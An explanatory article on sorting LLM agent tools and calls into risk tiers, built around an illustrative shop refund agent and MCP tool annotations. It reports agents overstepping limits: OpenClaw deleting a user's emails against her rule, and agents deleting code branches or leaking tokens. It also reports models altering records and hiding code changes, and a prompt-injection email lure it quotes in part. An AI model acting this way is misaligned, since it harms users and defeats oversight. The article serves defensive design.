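# Risk tiers for the tools of LLM agents: reading data, taking actions and calling other agents

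## Agent tools and the three kinds of hazard

A large language model on its own produces text. An LLM agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, in which the model chooses a tool, receives the result and continues until the task ends. The software developer Willison (2025) crowdsourced 211 definitions of "agent" before settling on this one in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal."

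A tool is a function outside the model that the agent can request, such as a database query or a payment. An agent affects the world only through its tools, so the same model can be harmless in one system and dangerous in another. One way to handle this is to sort tools, or individual tool calls, into risk tiers. Those in the same tier share the same controls because they could do similar harm.

Such sorting has become more necessary as agents have moved from looking things up to making changes. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) examined 177,436 public tools built for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which tool servers describe and offer tools to agents. Tools for making changes rose from 27% of usage to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein estimated usage from package downloads, which do not measure how often agents called the tools, and the sample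 excludes private tools that companies build for themselves.

### One tool call, step by step

Consider an online shop that pays 8,000 refunds a month, averaging $60 each, or $480,000 in total. (The shop and its figures are illustrative.) A support agent works through customers' emails on behalf of the shop's staff. It has six tools:

- `search_orders` looks up purchases and the customers who made them;
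- `read_inbox` fetches customers' emails;
- `update_address` changes a delivery address;
- `issue_refund` pays money back;
- `send_email` writes to a customer;
- `refund_agent` passes a refund case to a second agent, which has instructions and tools of its own.

Suppose a customer has written that order 1182 never arrived. The agent has read the email and found the order. The refund then takes five steps, following the flow in OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's documentation for developers:

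1. The runtime, which is the software around the model, sends the model the conversation so far and a definition of each tool. The definition gives the tool's name, its purpose and the arguments it accepts.
2. The model returns a structured request. It contains the name `issue_refund`, the arguments (order 1182, $60) and an identifier for this call.
3. The runtime runs the shop's refund code with those arguments, and the money moves.
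4. The runtime sends the code's output back to the model under the same identifier.
5. The model writes a final answer or requests another call. If it requests a call, the runtime goes back to step 3.

The model never runs the refund code. Microsoft's *Use the functions tool* describes the same arrangement, where the model returns a function call and the developer's code carries it out. Until step 3 the refund is only text, and the runtime can allow it, block it or hold it until a person approves.

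Not every runtime uses that opportunity for every tool. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a sandbox that restricts access to files and the network. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), the sandbox covers only the built-in tool for running commands, and tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

At step 4, Codex appends each result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt again with the next request. A sentence from an email that the agent read at its third call is therefore still in the prompt at its fortieth. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of calls before it answers the user.

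A rule that exists only in the prompt can also be lost, like any other text there. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and when a conversation nears that limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. SmarterArticles' blog post *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes an accident in February 2026 that a similar step appears to have caused. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest emails for deletion and to do nothing until she approved. The same workflow had gone well for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was much bigger. The software apparently lost the rule about waiting when it condensed the text, and the agent started deleting emails. She told it to stop from her phone, but this had no effect, and she had to run to the computer.

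### Data, action and orchestration tools

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* divides tools into three types. The last column of the table shows which type each of the shop's six tools belongs to.

| Type | Purpose | OpenAI's examples | The shop's tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Fetch the information a task needs | Query a transaction database, read a PDF, search the web | `search_orders`, `read_inbox` |
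| Action | Change a record or make something happen | Send an email or text, update a customer record, pass a ticket to a human | `update_address`, `issue_refund`, `send_email` |
| Orchestration | Give a task to another agent | Refund agent, research agent, writing agent | `refund_agent` |

Stein instead divides tools into perception, reasoning and action, where reasoning tools analyse data without affecting anything outside. This scheme has no separate category for agents that serve as tools, and it places a tool for configuring delegation to other agents among the high-stakes action tools. OpenAI's separate type for agents is useful for rating risk because what `refund_agent` does depends on a second model's choices, unlike `issue_refund`, whose effect depends on its code and arguments.

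An orchestration tool, or agent tool, is part of what OpenAI calls the manager pattern, in which one agent, the manager, calls other agents as it would any other tool. Each sub-agent works on its task and returns a result. In OpenAI's example, a user who deals only with the manager asks for a word in Spanish, French and Italian, and the manager calls three translation agents and combines their answers.

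A handoff instead transfers control to another agent. A triage agent that receives a question about a late delivery can hand the conversation to an order agent, which starts immediately with the latest state of the conversation and replies to the user directly. The order agent can't hand the conversation back unless the developer gives it a handoff for that purpose. According to OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs*, the choice between the two designs depends on whether the manager should be responsible for the reply, as when agents are tools, or the specialist should, as in a handoff.

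The shop uses the manager pattern. When the support agent calls `refund_agent`, the second agent runs its own loop, perhaps with a dozen tool calls. The support agent gets a single result, which it can check before replying to the customer. It could not do this after a handoff. A handoff still needs a rating. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a handoff is a type of tool, so a runtime can stop it at the same point as any other call.

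### What can go wrong with each kind

Tools that read data can expose secrets and let in hostile text. `search_orders` puts customers' addresses in the model's context, and a later `send_email` call can leak them. `read_inbox` adds whatever a stranger chose to write. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* describes a data-lookup agent that an attacker tricks into sending raw customer records instead of a summary. It also warns that data can leak without an attacker, when a model passes more of it to a connected tool than the user expected.

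An agent can overreach just by reading data. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the day's stated goals. One of the seven was to look through the user's bank activity to help with a trip budget. This changed nothing in the account, but the user had not asked the agent to look there.

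An agent that takes actions can cause damage directly, often before anyone can step in. Stein cites deployed agents that deleted databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and attributes these incidents to tools that let the agents take irreversible actions. A model's tools determine whether its tendency to err or misbehave leads to harm.

Delegating can bring in permissions that the calling agent never held, which can defeat least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. Suppose the shop took `issue_refund` away from the support agent but left it `refund_agent`. The support agent could still cause a payment by asking for one, and each further agent in the chain would add to the permissions within its reach. The sub-agent may have no way to tell that a request is unauthorized. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering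 post about the company's coding agent, explains that inside a sub-agent the calling agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so every task looks fully authorized, including one that the user never requested.

### Four causes of harm

The same post lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: an honest mistake, initiative beyond what the user would approve, prompt injection, and a model with a goal of its own. *Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, has only two categories, attacks on agents and accidental harm from "misaligned agent actions". Anthropic's list is more useful here, partly because it uses "misaligned" only for models that pursue their own ends.

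In an honest mistake, the agent has the facts wrong. For example, it might think a shared resource is a test copy, or confuse two of the shop's customers with the same name and refund the wrong one.

An agent may understand the user's goal and still do more than the user wanted. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour and has logged several cases internally. One agent deleted branches of code from a remote server, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to run migrations, which alter a database's structure, on a production database. The shop's agent would be overeager if a customer asked only where a parcel was and the agent, seeing that it was late, paid a refund.

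*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorts failures that users reported. In 498 reports (7.5%), the agent took actions outside the scope of its task, and in another 276 (4.2%) it took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking. In 81 reports (1.2%), the agent asked when it should have gone ahead. Only 42 (0.6%) involved improper delegation to sub-agents, but people can report only what they notice, and excessive permissions inside a sub-agent are easy to miss. These percentages are shares of complaints, not the rate at which agents overstep. SmarterArticles reports that researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found agents acting outside their granted authority in 19.2% of several thousand test runs. The rate could be quite different in an organization with its own tools and instructions.

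*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) points out that an agent can go well outside its authorized scope without causing harm, and that a test that scores only consequences would mark such a run as safe. The refund may please the customer with the late parcel, but the shop still has an agent that pays out money without authority, and the next payment may be worse.

In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in content that the agent reads, to redirect it. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* specifies that these instructions come from a third party, neither the user nor the AI. The support agent works for the shop, so customers are third parties, and any customer's email could contain an injection.

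These attacks can look like ordinary correspondence. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. The email reads like a follow-up to a meeting about a restructuring, but partway down it includes instructions for the reader's AI assistant. They say the assistant has full authorization to retrieve employee profiles and should submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". The attack worked in 50% of tests when the user had asked for detailed research on the day's emails. This result covers only one attack and one user request, and newer models may resist it, but the shop's agent could receive a similar email at any time because it reads strangers' emails all day.

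The last cause is a model that pursues aims of its own, for which the evidence is thinner. Anthropic wrote in its post on auto mode, which launched on 24 March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026), that it did not currently see this in practice, though it tests every model for it. In April, Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, and did not believe it had dangerous coherent goals. It had seen that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to complete tasks, but this is closer to overeagerness. Since 2025, the company's alignment researchers have used constructed scenarios to study models that pursue their own aims. In 2026, Anthropic published case studies in which models altered records and hid a code change, acting on their own motivation against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model. A shop has little reason to expect this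 from its support agent today, but it would be unwise to choose controls that depend on the model's good intentions.

### Why one tier has to hold against all four

A call reaches the runtime as a tool name and some arguments, so a request to refund $60 on order 1182 looks the same whether the agent confused two customers, took pity on one, obeyed a planted instruction or had some purpose of its own. The cause can be unclear even afterwards. According to Anthropic's log, the agent deleted the branches because it misinterpreted an instruction. That sounds like an honest mistake, but the company classes the incident as overeagerness. When Yue asked her agent about the deletions, it said it remembered her rule and had violated it, although the rule had apparently dropped out of its context before it acted.

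Anthropic's approach is to block dangerous actions regardless of what caused them. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the user's passwords to a web address, and the agent tries to follow it. A second model, the classifier, checks each action before it runs. It is not given the file, but it can still block the call because the user did not ask for passwords to be sent to an outside address.

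Different causes call for different remedies to some extent. OpenAI recommends clearer policies and worked examples in the prompt to reduce misunderstandings, and some companies sell filters that look for hostile text to guard against injection. These measures make a bad call less likely, but none of them limits the damage when one gets through, and OpenAI says the filters do not usually catch fully developed attacks. OpenAI compares the agent to a human support worker who can give refunds and whom some customers will lie to. Employers give that worker rules but expect some lies to succeed, so the payment system also limits how much the worker can refund.

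The size of that limit matters because the four causes do not produce equal losses. If the shop's agent wrongly paid one refund in every thousand by honest mistake, the shop would lose eight refunds a month, or about $480 at the average amount. An attacker who controls the arguments will ask for more than the average, and a single injected refund of $5,000 would cost more than ten months of those mistakes (all figures are illustrative). A tier based on the typical error would therefore rate `issue_refund` too low. The rating has to reflect, among other factors, the largest refund the tool will pay.

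## Choosing the properties that set a tool's tier

A tool's tier could depend on several properties, including the largest refund it can pay. OpenAI advises developers to rate every tool low, medium or high risk based on factors such as these four: whether it only reads or also writes, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs, and its financial impact. The runtime can then use the rating, for example to run extra checks before a high-risk call or pass the call to a human. OpenAI recommends that people oversee high-risk actions, such as cancelling orders, authorizing large refunds and making payments, until there is more confidence in the agent.

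OpenAI does not explain how to combine the factors. `update_address` writes to a database, but staff can usually change the address back, the tool needs few permissions, and no money moves, so one developer might rate it low risk and another medium. The phrase "large refunds" also implies that one tool can deserve two ratings, because the same tool issues small refunds.

NIST, the US standards agency, published a longer list in August 2025. Its *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* reports on a workshop it held with its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and about 140 experts. Participants proposed seven ways to classify tools: by function, access, risk, reliability, the form in which the agent uses them, how well people can monitor them, and how much discretion the agent has. They did not settle on one, and some suggested combining several. CAISI developed two of them, function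 and access, into taxonomies. It also warned that a risk-based scheme depends on where a tool is deployed, so two companies could reasonably put the same tool in different tiers.

Three properties from these discussions and later research are worth adding to OpenAI's four: blast radius (how many records, people or systems one call can affect), visibility to outsiders, and trust in the environment.

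### Read or write

Whether a tool writes is usually the easiest property to establish, and it predicts whether a call can change anything. HTTP, the protocol behind the web, has a well-developed version of this distinction. Every request has a method, such as GET to fetch a page or POST to submit data. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022) defines a method as safe if it is "essentially read-only", meaning that the client neither requests nor expects any change on the server. GET is safe by this definition, but POST, PUT (which replaces a resource) and DELETE are not.

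The definition covers only what the client requests, and the server may do other things. Most servers log each request, and a GET request sent by clicking an advertisement often charges the advertiser. Under the standard, the client is not accountable for these side effects because it did not request them. That is a fair way to assign blame, but a risk tier has to cover everything a call causes, including these side effects.

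The distinction was meant to let programs follow links automatically without doing damage, which works only if websites respect it. Some web editing software put commands in its links, such as `page?do=delete`, so a program that checked every link on a site could delete its pages. The standard requires site owners to disable such actions for safe methods. An agent's tools can have the same fault. For instance, `search_orders` might also mark each order it finds as reviewed. MCP annotations can label a tool as read-only, but they don't guarantee that it is.

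Fielding and colleagues include two more rules that resemble today's controls on agents. Software should make users aware of an unsafe request before sending it, and it can restrict automatic use of unsafe methods while it processes untrusted content.

HTTP also defines a second property, idempotence, which means that several identical requests have the same intended effect as one. PUT, DELETE and all the safe methods are idempotent, but POST is not. If a connection fails before the reply arrives, the client can repeat a PUT, but repeating a POST might carry out the action twice. If the shop's runtime lost the reply to a $60 refund and tried again, the customer could receive $120.

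An idempotent call can still be destructive. Deleting the order database twice has the same effect as deleting it once, but the first deletion still destroys the data. Idempotence is therefore more useful for deciding which calls the runtime may retry than for setting a tier. Developers can also make a tool idempotent by design. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a work-order system with 85 tools, in which every tool that changes something takes a key identifying the request. If the same key arrives again within 24 hours, the system returns the earlier result instead of acting again.

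A tool's HTTP method is not enough to set its tier, because some reads look like writes. InfoQ's *IETF Publishes RFC 10008, Adding the QUERY Method for Safe Requests* (2026) explains that a GET search has to put its filters in the web address, where they run into length limits and leak into access logs. A POST request can carry a complicated search in its body, but nothing marks it as safe. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, June 2026) introduced a method that is safe and idempotent and also has a body. On a service that has not adopted QUERY, a POST request may be a deletion or a long search.

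Even a correct "read" or "write" label leaves out much about a tool's risk. A tool that only reads can still do harm, and "write" covers both saving a draft and wiping a database. Pan and Hou class 45 of their 85 tools as read tools but rate only 44 of the 85 as low risk, so they must have rated at least one read tool above low risk.

### Reversibility, permissions and money

Reversibility predicts whether a mistake will take an hour to fix or cause a permanent loss, but it depends on how soon someone notices the mistake. Restoring an old delivery address takes seconds, but if a shop learns of the error only when the customer complains a week later, the parcel has already gone. For the shop, `update_address` is reversible only if staff are likely to notice a mistake before the parcel leaves. Better monitoring can therefore make a tool more reversible.

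Some effects spread before anyone undoes them. NIST asks separately whether an action is stateful, meaning that its effects linger and compound. Suppose the agent wrongly notes on a customer's record that she is entitled to free returns. Deleting the note will not recover the refunds that later calls paid because of it. Reversibility is also a poor guide to leaks. A search leaves nothing to undo, but nobody can take back an address that a stranger has read.

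The account permissions a tool needs indicate the worst it could do if its code failed or an attacker took it over. Pan and Hou split permissions into two checks, one for which tools a role may use and one for which records it may use them on. A store manager, for example, can search maintenance tickets, but only for their own store. The second check is easy to forget when rating a tool, but permission to refund the order under discussion is much narrower than permission to refund any order.

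A tool's permissions can make it look more or less dangerous than it is. `issue_refund` might log in to a payment service with an account that can pay anyone, while its code pays only the card that the customer originally used. Permission to send email is common and sounds minor, but it is enough to leak whatever the agent has read.

Money is the only factor with its own unit, so limits on it are easy to write and check. But it doesn't measure harms without a price, and the amount per call can mislead because calls add up. For example, fifty refunds of $100 would cost a shop as much as one refund of $5,000.

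### Blast radius and visibility

A tool's blast radius is the number of people or records that a mistake could affect. A wrong email to one customer calls for an apology, while the same email to every customer could occupy the support team for days. But blast radius does not measure how badly each person or record is affected. Deleting one customer's only copy of a contract could do more harm than misspelling a thousand names.

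If outsiders can see the result of a tool call, the company probably can't correct a mistake privately, and the call could leak private data. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) rates a draft email as less risky than a sent one, although the text may be identical. However, visibility to outsiders doesn't account for damage inside the company. If an agent deleted the shop's order history, customers might not notice for days.

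### Trust in the environment

CAISI's taxonomy by access combines write permission with the environment in which the agent works. NIST fills its grid with examples of whole systems:

| Environment | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Retrieval from a chosen set of documents | Use of one application through its screen or programming interface | Coding agent in a trusted code repository |
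| Untrusted | Deep research | Browser use | Computer use |

Constrained write means the tool restricts which changes the agent can make. The shop's `issue_refund`, for example, can pay refunds but can't run arbitrary commands on the payment system. Agents have full write access when they can operate a computer much as a person does.

The grid's rows show how likely an attack is, and its columns show what an attack or a mistake could do. The six cells have no overall ranking. For example, a coding agent in a trusted repository can do more damage with one command than a research agent can, but the research agent is more likely to encounter a planted instruction.

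Trust is better treated as a property of the whole agent than of each tool. A customer's email stays in the prompt, so the support agent works in an untrusted environment whichever tool it uses. `issue_refund` therefore belongs in the untrusted row with `read_inbox`, even though the shop owns the payment system. A trusted environment also doesn't protect against honest mistakes.

### Rating a tool or rating a call

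Three research schemes from 2026 turn these properties into ratings. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, needed risk labels to train classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict how risky its next tool call will be. They sorted 968 tools by keyword and rated 920 as low risk, 27 as medium and 21 as high. Pan and Hou give each tool one of three modes (read, write or commit) and a separate risk level, which the system adjusts for each call. Younesi uses four tiers, R0 to R3, in a system that decides at each step whether a small model should act or hand over to a stronger one.

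| | Tatsat and Shater | Pan and Hou | Younesi |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets the rating | The tool, by keyword | The tool, with a risk level adjusted for each call | The call, including its arguments |
| Bottom | Low: search and lookup | Read: no side effects | R0: read-only |
| Middle | Medium: contained writes, such as creating a file | Write: changes within the caller's own scope | R1: reversible and minor, such as a draft email; R2: visible outside, or involving money or privacy |
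| Top | High: logins, outbound messages, running commands | Commit: irreversible, or reaching beyond the caller's scope | R3: destructive or hard to reverse, such as permanent deletion |

The schemes rate ordinary actions differently. The keyword scheme puts sending an email in its top level, but Younesi rates an email to one outside recipient as only R2.

Assigning tiers by keyword is quick, which is useful with hundreds of tools and no access to their code, but it can produce odd results. The tool `run-code` is rated medium while `exec` and `python_exec` are rated high, though all three appear to run code. In a trading scenario, cancelling an order was rated medium, whereas OpenAI lists cancelling customers' orders among its high-risk actions. Tatsat and Shater call the scheme heuristic.

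Having 95% of the tools in one tier also makes it hard to tell whether a classifier has learned anything. In one of their tests, 876 of 987 tool calls were labeled low, so always answering "low" would have been right 88.8% of the time. Their classifier was right 90.3% of the time. On a different benchmark, it matched the expected labels on only 46.6% of calls. They attribute some of that drop to differences in tools and prompts, and warn that the risk labels need extra care when the set of tools changes.

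The larger problem with keywords is that they ignore arguments. `issue_refund` has the same name whether it pays $60 or $5,000.

Pan and Hou deal with this by arithmetic. Each tool starts at low (0), medium (1), high (2) or critical (3). The system then adds or subtracts a level for each condition that a call meets:

final risk = starting level + sum of adjustments, kept between 0 and 3

A call goes up one level for each of these conditions it meets: it affects more than ten entities, it is a batch of more than five items, it can't be undone, it crosses from one of the company's brands to another, or it overwrites published content. It goes down one level if it affects a single entity, and one if it stays within the caller's own store. A person has to approve any call at level 2 or above.

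Suppose a tool that creates maintenance tickets starts at low, with a score of 0. A call that creates fifty tickets gains one point for being a batch and another for affecting more than ten entities, so it scores 2 and waits for approval. If all fifty tickets are for the caller's own store, the score is 1, or medium, and the call runs at once. Pan and Hou's own example of fifty tickets is rated medium, which fits the second case.

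The same rules would not work for the shop. Suppose `issue_refund` starts at medium and the shop considers refunds irreversible. A refund to one customer scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and runs without approval, even if it is for $5,000. If the tool starts at high, the score is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, and even a $60 refund needs a person's approval. No starting level can separate a $60 refund from a $5,000 one, because none of the adjustments depends on the amount. This isn't a flaw in a system for managing work orders, but a company that borrows another system's conditions needs to check them against the most harmful calls its own tools could make.

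Because the formula adds and subtracts, the discount for affecting only one customer cancels the penalty for being irreversible, even though that customer's loss still can't be undone. The formula also scores each call separately, so an agent that made fifty calls for one ticket each would be rated low every time.

Over four weeks and 1,247 calls to write and commit tools, Pan and Hou counted 23 unnecessary escalations, a low false-alarm rate of 1.8%. This rate does not measure how many risky calls the rules let through.

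Younesi goes furthest in rating individual calls, with tiers based on reversibility and blast radius. Two calls to the same tool can get different tiers, and his example is a narrow read and a bulk export. But the descriptions of R1 to R3 all concern changes, and an export changes nothing, so it is unclear which tier the export should get. Anyone who adopts the scheme would have to add a rule for large reads.

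There is little evidence yet that the tiers improve an agent's decisions. In a test with 52 tasks, Younesi compared the system with and without its risk information, letting each version hand over the same share of steps. Each completed 43 tasks. The version with risk information took two wrong actions rated R2 or higher, and the version without it took three, a difference Younesi considers too small to be conclusive. The test contained no R3 actions. He describes the tiers as research annotations and does not claim that they guarantee safety.

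Even so, the case for rating calls holds without this experiment, because the harm from many tools varies with their arguments. The drawback is that the runtime has to inspect those arguments and sometimes look up other facts, such as when a parcel ships.

### Where agent tools belong

Rating individual calls is difficult when the tool is another agent. The argument of `refund_agent` is a task in ordinary language, such as "sort out order 1182", with no amount for the runtime to check.

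CAISI's taxonomy by function has the same three headings as Stein's (perception, reasoning and action) and puts tools that call other agents under action. That heading is very broad as a guide to risk. It covers everything that affects the environment directly: logging in, operating a computer, running code, using other software, moving robots, making phone calls and interacting with other agents. The examples of interacting with other agents include sub-agents that can interact with the outside world and agents belonging to third parties, but also multi-agent simulations, which may affect nothing outside the simulation.

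Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view of delegation in *SemaClaw*, which describes an open-source framework where personal agents can work in teams. The framework divides tools into internal ones, which need no consent, and external ones, which by default need the user's consent for each call. Passing a task to another agent counts as internal, as do searching memory and managing the workspace. The paper's reason is that internal tools can't affect anything outside the agent's own environment.

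CAISI's choice assumes that the second agent may act on the world, so delegating is a way of acting. SemaClaw's treats delegating as harmless, on the assumption that something will stop the second agent before it does anything external. That assumption is reasonable within SemaClaw, where all the agents share one approval system and an external call by any of them should trigger a request to the user. It would not be reasonable for an agent that another company runs, or for one whose tools bypass the approval system.

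The assumption also depends on every tool classed as internal actually being internal. Zhu and colleagues list outbound message delivery among the built-in tools that need no approval. If those messages can go to anyone other than the user, a second agent could send private data out without approval.

### A four-tier decision table

The table below combines most of these properties for the shop. For each call, the runtime starts at tier 4 and works down, stopping at the first description that fits. If it can't rule a condition out, it treats the condition as met. The limits of $500 and ten customers are examples, and another company would choose its own.

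| Tier | A call belongs here if it | The shop's calls |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | takes one customer's refunds for the day above $500, or does something irreversible or visible outside the shop to more than ten customers | `issue_refund` for $5,000; `send_email` to 200 customers; `refund_agent` |
| 3 | moves any money, reaches anyone outside the shop, has an effect that staff are unlikely to notice in time to undo, or returns private data on more than ten customers | `issue_refund` for $60; `send_email` to one customer; `update_address` for a parcel leaving today; `search_orders` for all of last month's orders |
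| 2 | makes a change that staff can undo in time, returns private data on two to ten customers, or returns text that outsiders wrote | `update_address` for a parcel leaving next week; `read_inbox` |
| 1 | only returns the shop's own data about one customer | `search_orders` for order 1182, without the customer's delivery notes |

Taking the highest tier that fits prevents a small blast radius from offsetting a large payment, as it could if scores were added and subtracted. The daily total stops an attacker from splitting $5,000 into fifty refunds to one customer, but an attacker with many accounts could still spread the money among them.

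Two of the seven properties, account permissions and trust in the environment, do not have a line of their own. The rule about doubt covers account permissions. If `issue_refund` has permission to pay any card and its code doesn't prevent this, the runtime has to treat such a payment as possible. Trust in the environment is covered by an assumption behind the whole table, that any argument could have come from an attacker. A company whose agent reads only documents by its own staff could reasonably set higher limits.

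`refund_agent` is in tier 4 because its argument doesn't limit what the second agent will pay. If the shop's runtime also rated every call the second agent makes, `refund_agent` could be in a lower tier.

Rating each call separately helps most with `issue_refund`. Suppose 40 of the shop's 8,000 monthly refunds bring a customer's total for the day above $500. Rating each call puts those 40 in tier 4 and leaves the other 7,960 in tier 3. A single tier based on the tool's worst call would put all 8,000 in tier 4, while one based on its typical call would treat a $5,000 refund the same as a $60 one.

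Some runtimes can apply rules only to a tool's name. In that case, the shop could split `issue_refund` into two tools and give each a fixed tier. The first tool's code would refuse any payment that would take a customer past the limit, and the second tool would handle those payments.

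## Checking what a tool really does

Looking up order 1182 with `search_orders` belongs in tier 1 only if the tool returns that customer's data and does nothing else. The shop can't tell this from the tool's name, so before relying on the rating it has to check the tool's code and the database account the tool logs in with.

### Building the inventory

The first step is to list every tool the agent can call. For tools on an MCP server, the runtime gets the list by sending a `tools/list` request. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the current specification, gives each entry a name and an argument schema, usually a description and sometimes annotations. No field records which credentials the tool uses or what its code does.

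A name identifies a tool only within one server. Two servers can each offer a tool called `search`, where one searches the public web and the other searches staff files, so the inventory should record the server along with the name. A server may also offer different tools to different accounts. A test account might get fewer tools than the production account, so the shop should request the list with the agent's production credentials.

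Some tools don't appear on any server's list. Runtimes have built-in tools, such as the one Codex uses to run commands. `refund_agent` also has its own tools, which need entries because the support agent can use them by delegating to it. For every tool, the shop should write down who operates it, which version is running, which account it uses, what that account can do and when someone last checked.

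### MCP's four annotations

Since March 2025, the author of an MCP server has been able to attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog, gives the default for each hint and an example of how a client could use it. (The client is the part of the runtime that communicates with tool servers.)

| Hint | Question it answers | Default | What a client may do if the hint is true |
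|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | False | Skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | If the tool makes changes, can they destroy something rather than only add to it? | True | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the call with the same arguments? | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | Does the tool deal with outside people or systems? | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

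By default, a client should treat an unlabelled tool as one that may destroy data, reach outside systems and do further damage if repeated. An unlabelled tool that nobody has checked likewise starts in tier 4 of the shop's table. According to the post, clients vary in how strictly they apply the client defaults.

Even accurate hints leave out much of what a tier depends on. The post advises tool authors to set `destructiveHint` to false for operations that only add something. `issue_refund` adds a payment and `send_email` adds a message, so an honest author could label both as non-destructive. A client that warned users only about destructive tools would let a $5,000 refund through without a warning. None of the hints covers money, blast radius or the amount of private data that a read returns. The hints also describe the whole tool rather than each call.

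`openWorldHint` is also ambiguous, because "outside" can mean outside the company's network or outside the machine the server runs on. If the shop hosts its own mail server, someone who thought only about the network could label `read_inbox` as closed, even though strangers write the emails. The post recommends treating anything external as a possible source of untrusted content, and for an inbox, who wrote the text matters more than where the server is.

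### Hints and enforced limits

When MCP's developers were reviewing the first proposal for annotations, the protocol's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer, another participant, argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even a tool's display title. The developers compromised by calling every annotation a hint, requiring clients to distrust hints unless they come from a trusted server, and letting each client decide how much weight to give them.

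Spahr-Summers's question is hardest to answer for `readOnlyHint`. Skipping a confirmation makes sense only if the label is true, and the operator of a malicious server has good reason to apply it falsely. The rule about trusted servers helps only if clients distinguish them from untrusted ones. According to the post, most clients trust any installed server, so they trust one downloaded from a stranger as much as a company's own software.

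The hints are more useful when a company runs its own servers, because it knows who wrote the labels and can correct them. It can also combine them with other evidence, so that one false label does not decide the outcome. A company can reasonably let labels from strangers raise a tool's tier but never lower it, because a dishonest operator gains little by admitting that a tool is destructive.

The post separates hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which are enforced. If the database account behind `search_orders` has no permission to delete, the tool can't delete orders through that account, regardless of its label or code. A firewall rule that blocks outside connections works the same way. When setting tiers, the shop can treat an enforced limit as a reason to lower a rating, but a hint alone should not be enough.

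Five proposals for richer labels were open in March 2026. GitHub and OpenAI wrote one of them, for labels on the trustworthiness and sensitivity of data, after finding gaps in production. Others included `secretHint` and `unsafeOutputHint`. An interest group formed to consider the proposals together, but Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* allows it only to make recommendations.

None of the five had become part of MCP by November 2026. *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists no new tool annotations in the July revision of the specification, and the project's index of accepted proposals, which has entries up to October, includes none of the five. The roadmap, updated on 16 November, schedules the next release for 30 March 2027 and lists no new tool hints (Model Context Protocol, 2026). It does include "primitive annotations", but these are labels for the intended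 audience and priority of a piece of content, and the maintainers may abandon these labels.

The proposals could still succeed, since the roadmap allows for work that it doesn't list, but older proposals need a sponsor before their next formal review. Under Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, a proposal without a sponsor after 180 days becomes dormant, and its authors can revive it by finding a sponsor. For now, a company that rates tools has the same four hints as in 2025.

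### How many tools have labels

Most published tools have no labels. Earlier studies mostly looked at popular or hand-picked servers, which tend to be in better condition than most. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 servers at random from the official registry and tried to start each one once, without repairs or credentials. Only 195 worked. Another 150 failed to start properly, 53 needed credentials, and the packages for two were unavailable.

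The working servers offered 2,766 tools. Every tool had a valid definition, but 1,626 of them (58.8%) had no annotations. In a hand-picked set of well-known servers, 41.5% of the tools had none.

One of the 195 servers offered no tools. Of the other 194, 72 had labels on every tool and 122 had labels on none. Server authors apparently decide once for the whole server whether to label its tools, so a missing label, such as `destructiveHint`, is weak evidence of whether a particular tool is harmless or dangerous.

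Afsar counted labels without testing whether they were accurate, so the share of tools with correct labels could be well below 41.2%. The sample also covers only packages that users install from npm, the main repository for JavaScript software, so it excludes servers that run only on someone else's machines. Those made up about half of the registry in August 2026.

### Audits of over-privileged servers

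An MCP server is over-privileged if it can do more than its job requires. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents a program that looks for risky capabilities such as running commands, writing files and opening network connections. Its code scan searches the source code and tool descriptions for suspicious patterns, such as the Python function `subprocess.run`. Its sandbox run starts the server in an isolated container, sends it hostile arguments and records what it does to files, processes and the network.

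They tried both methods on nine servers that other developers had made vulnerable on purpose. The code scan flagged both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript servers, because the scanner can't analyse JavaScript. The sandbox run flagged all nine. The gap is serious because so many MCP servers come from npm. If a scanner doesn't support a server's language, an empty report is no evidence that the server is safe.

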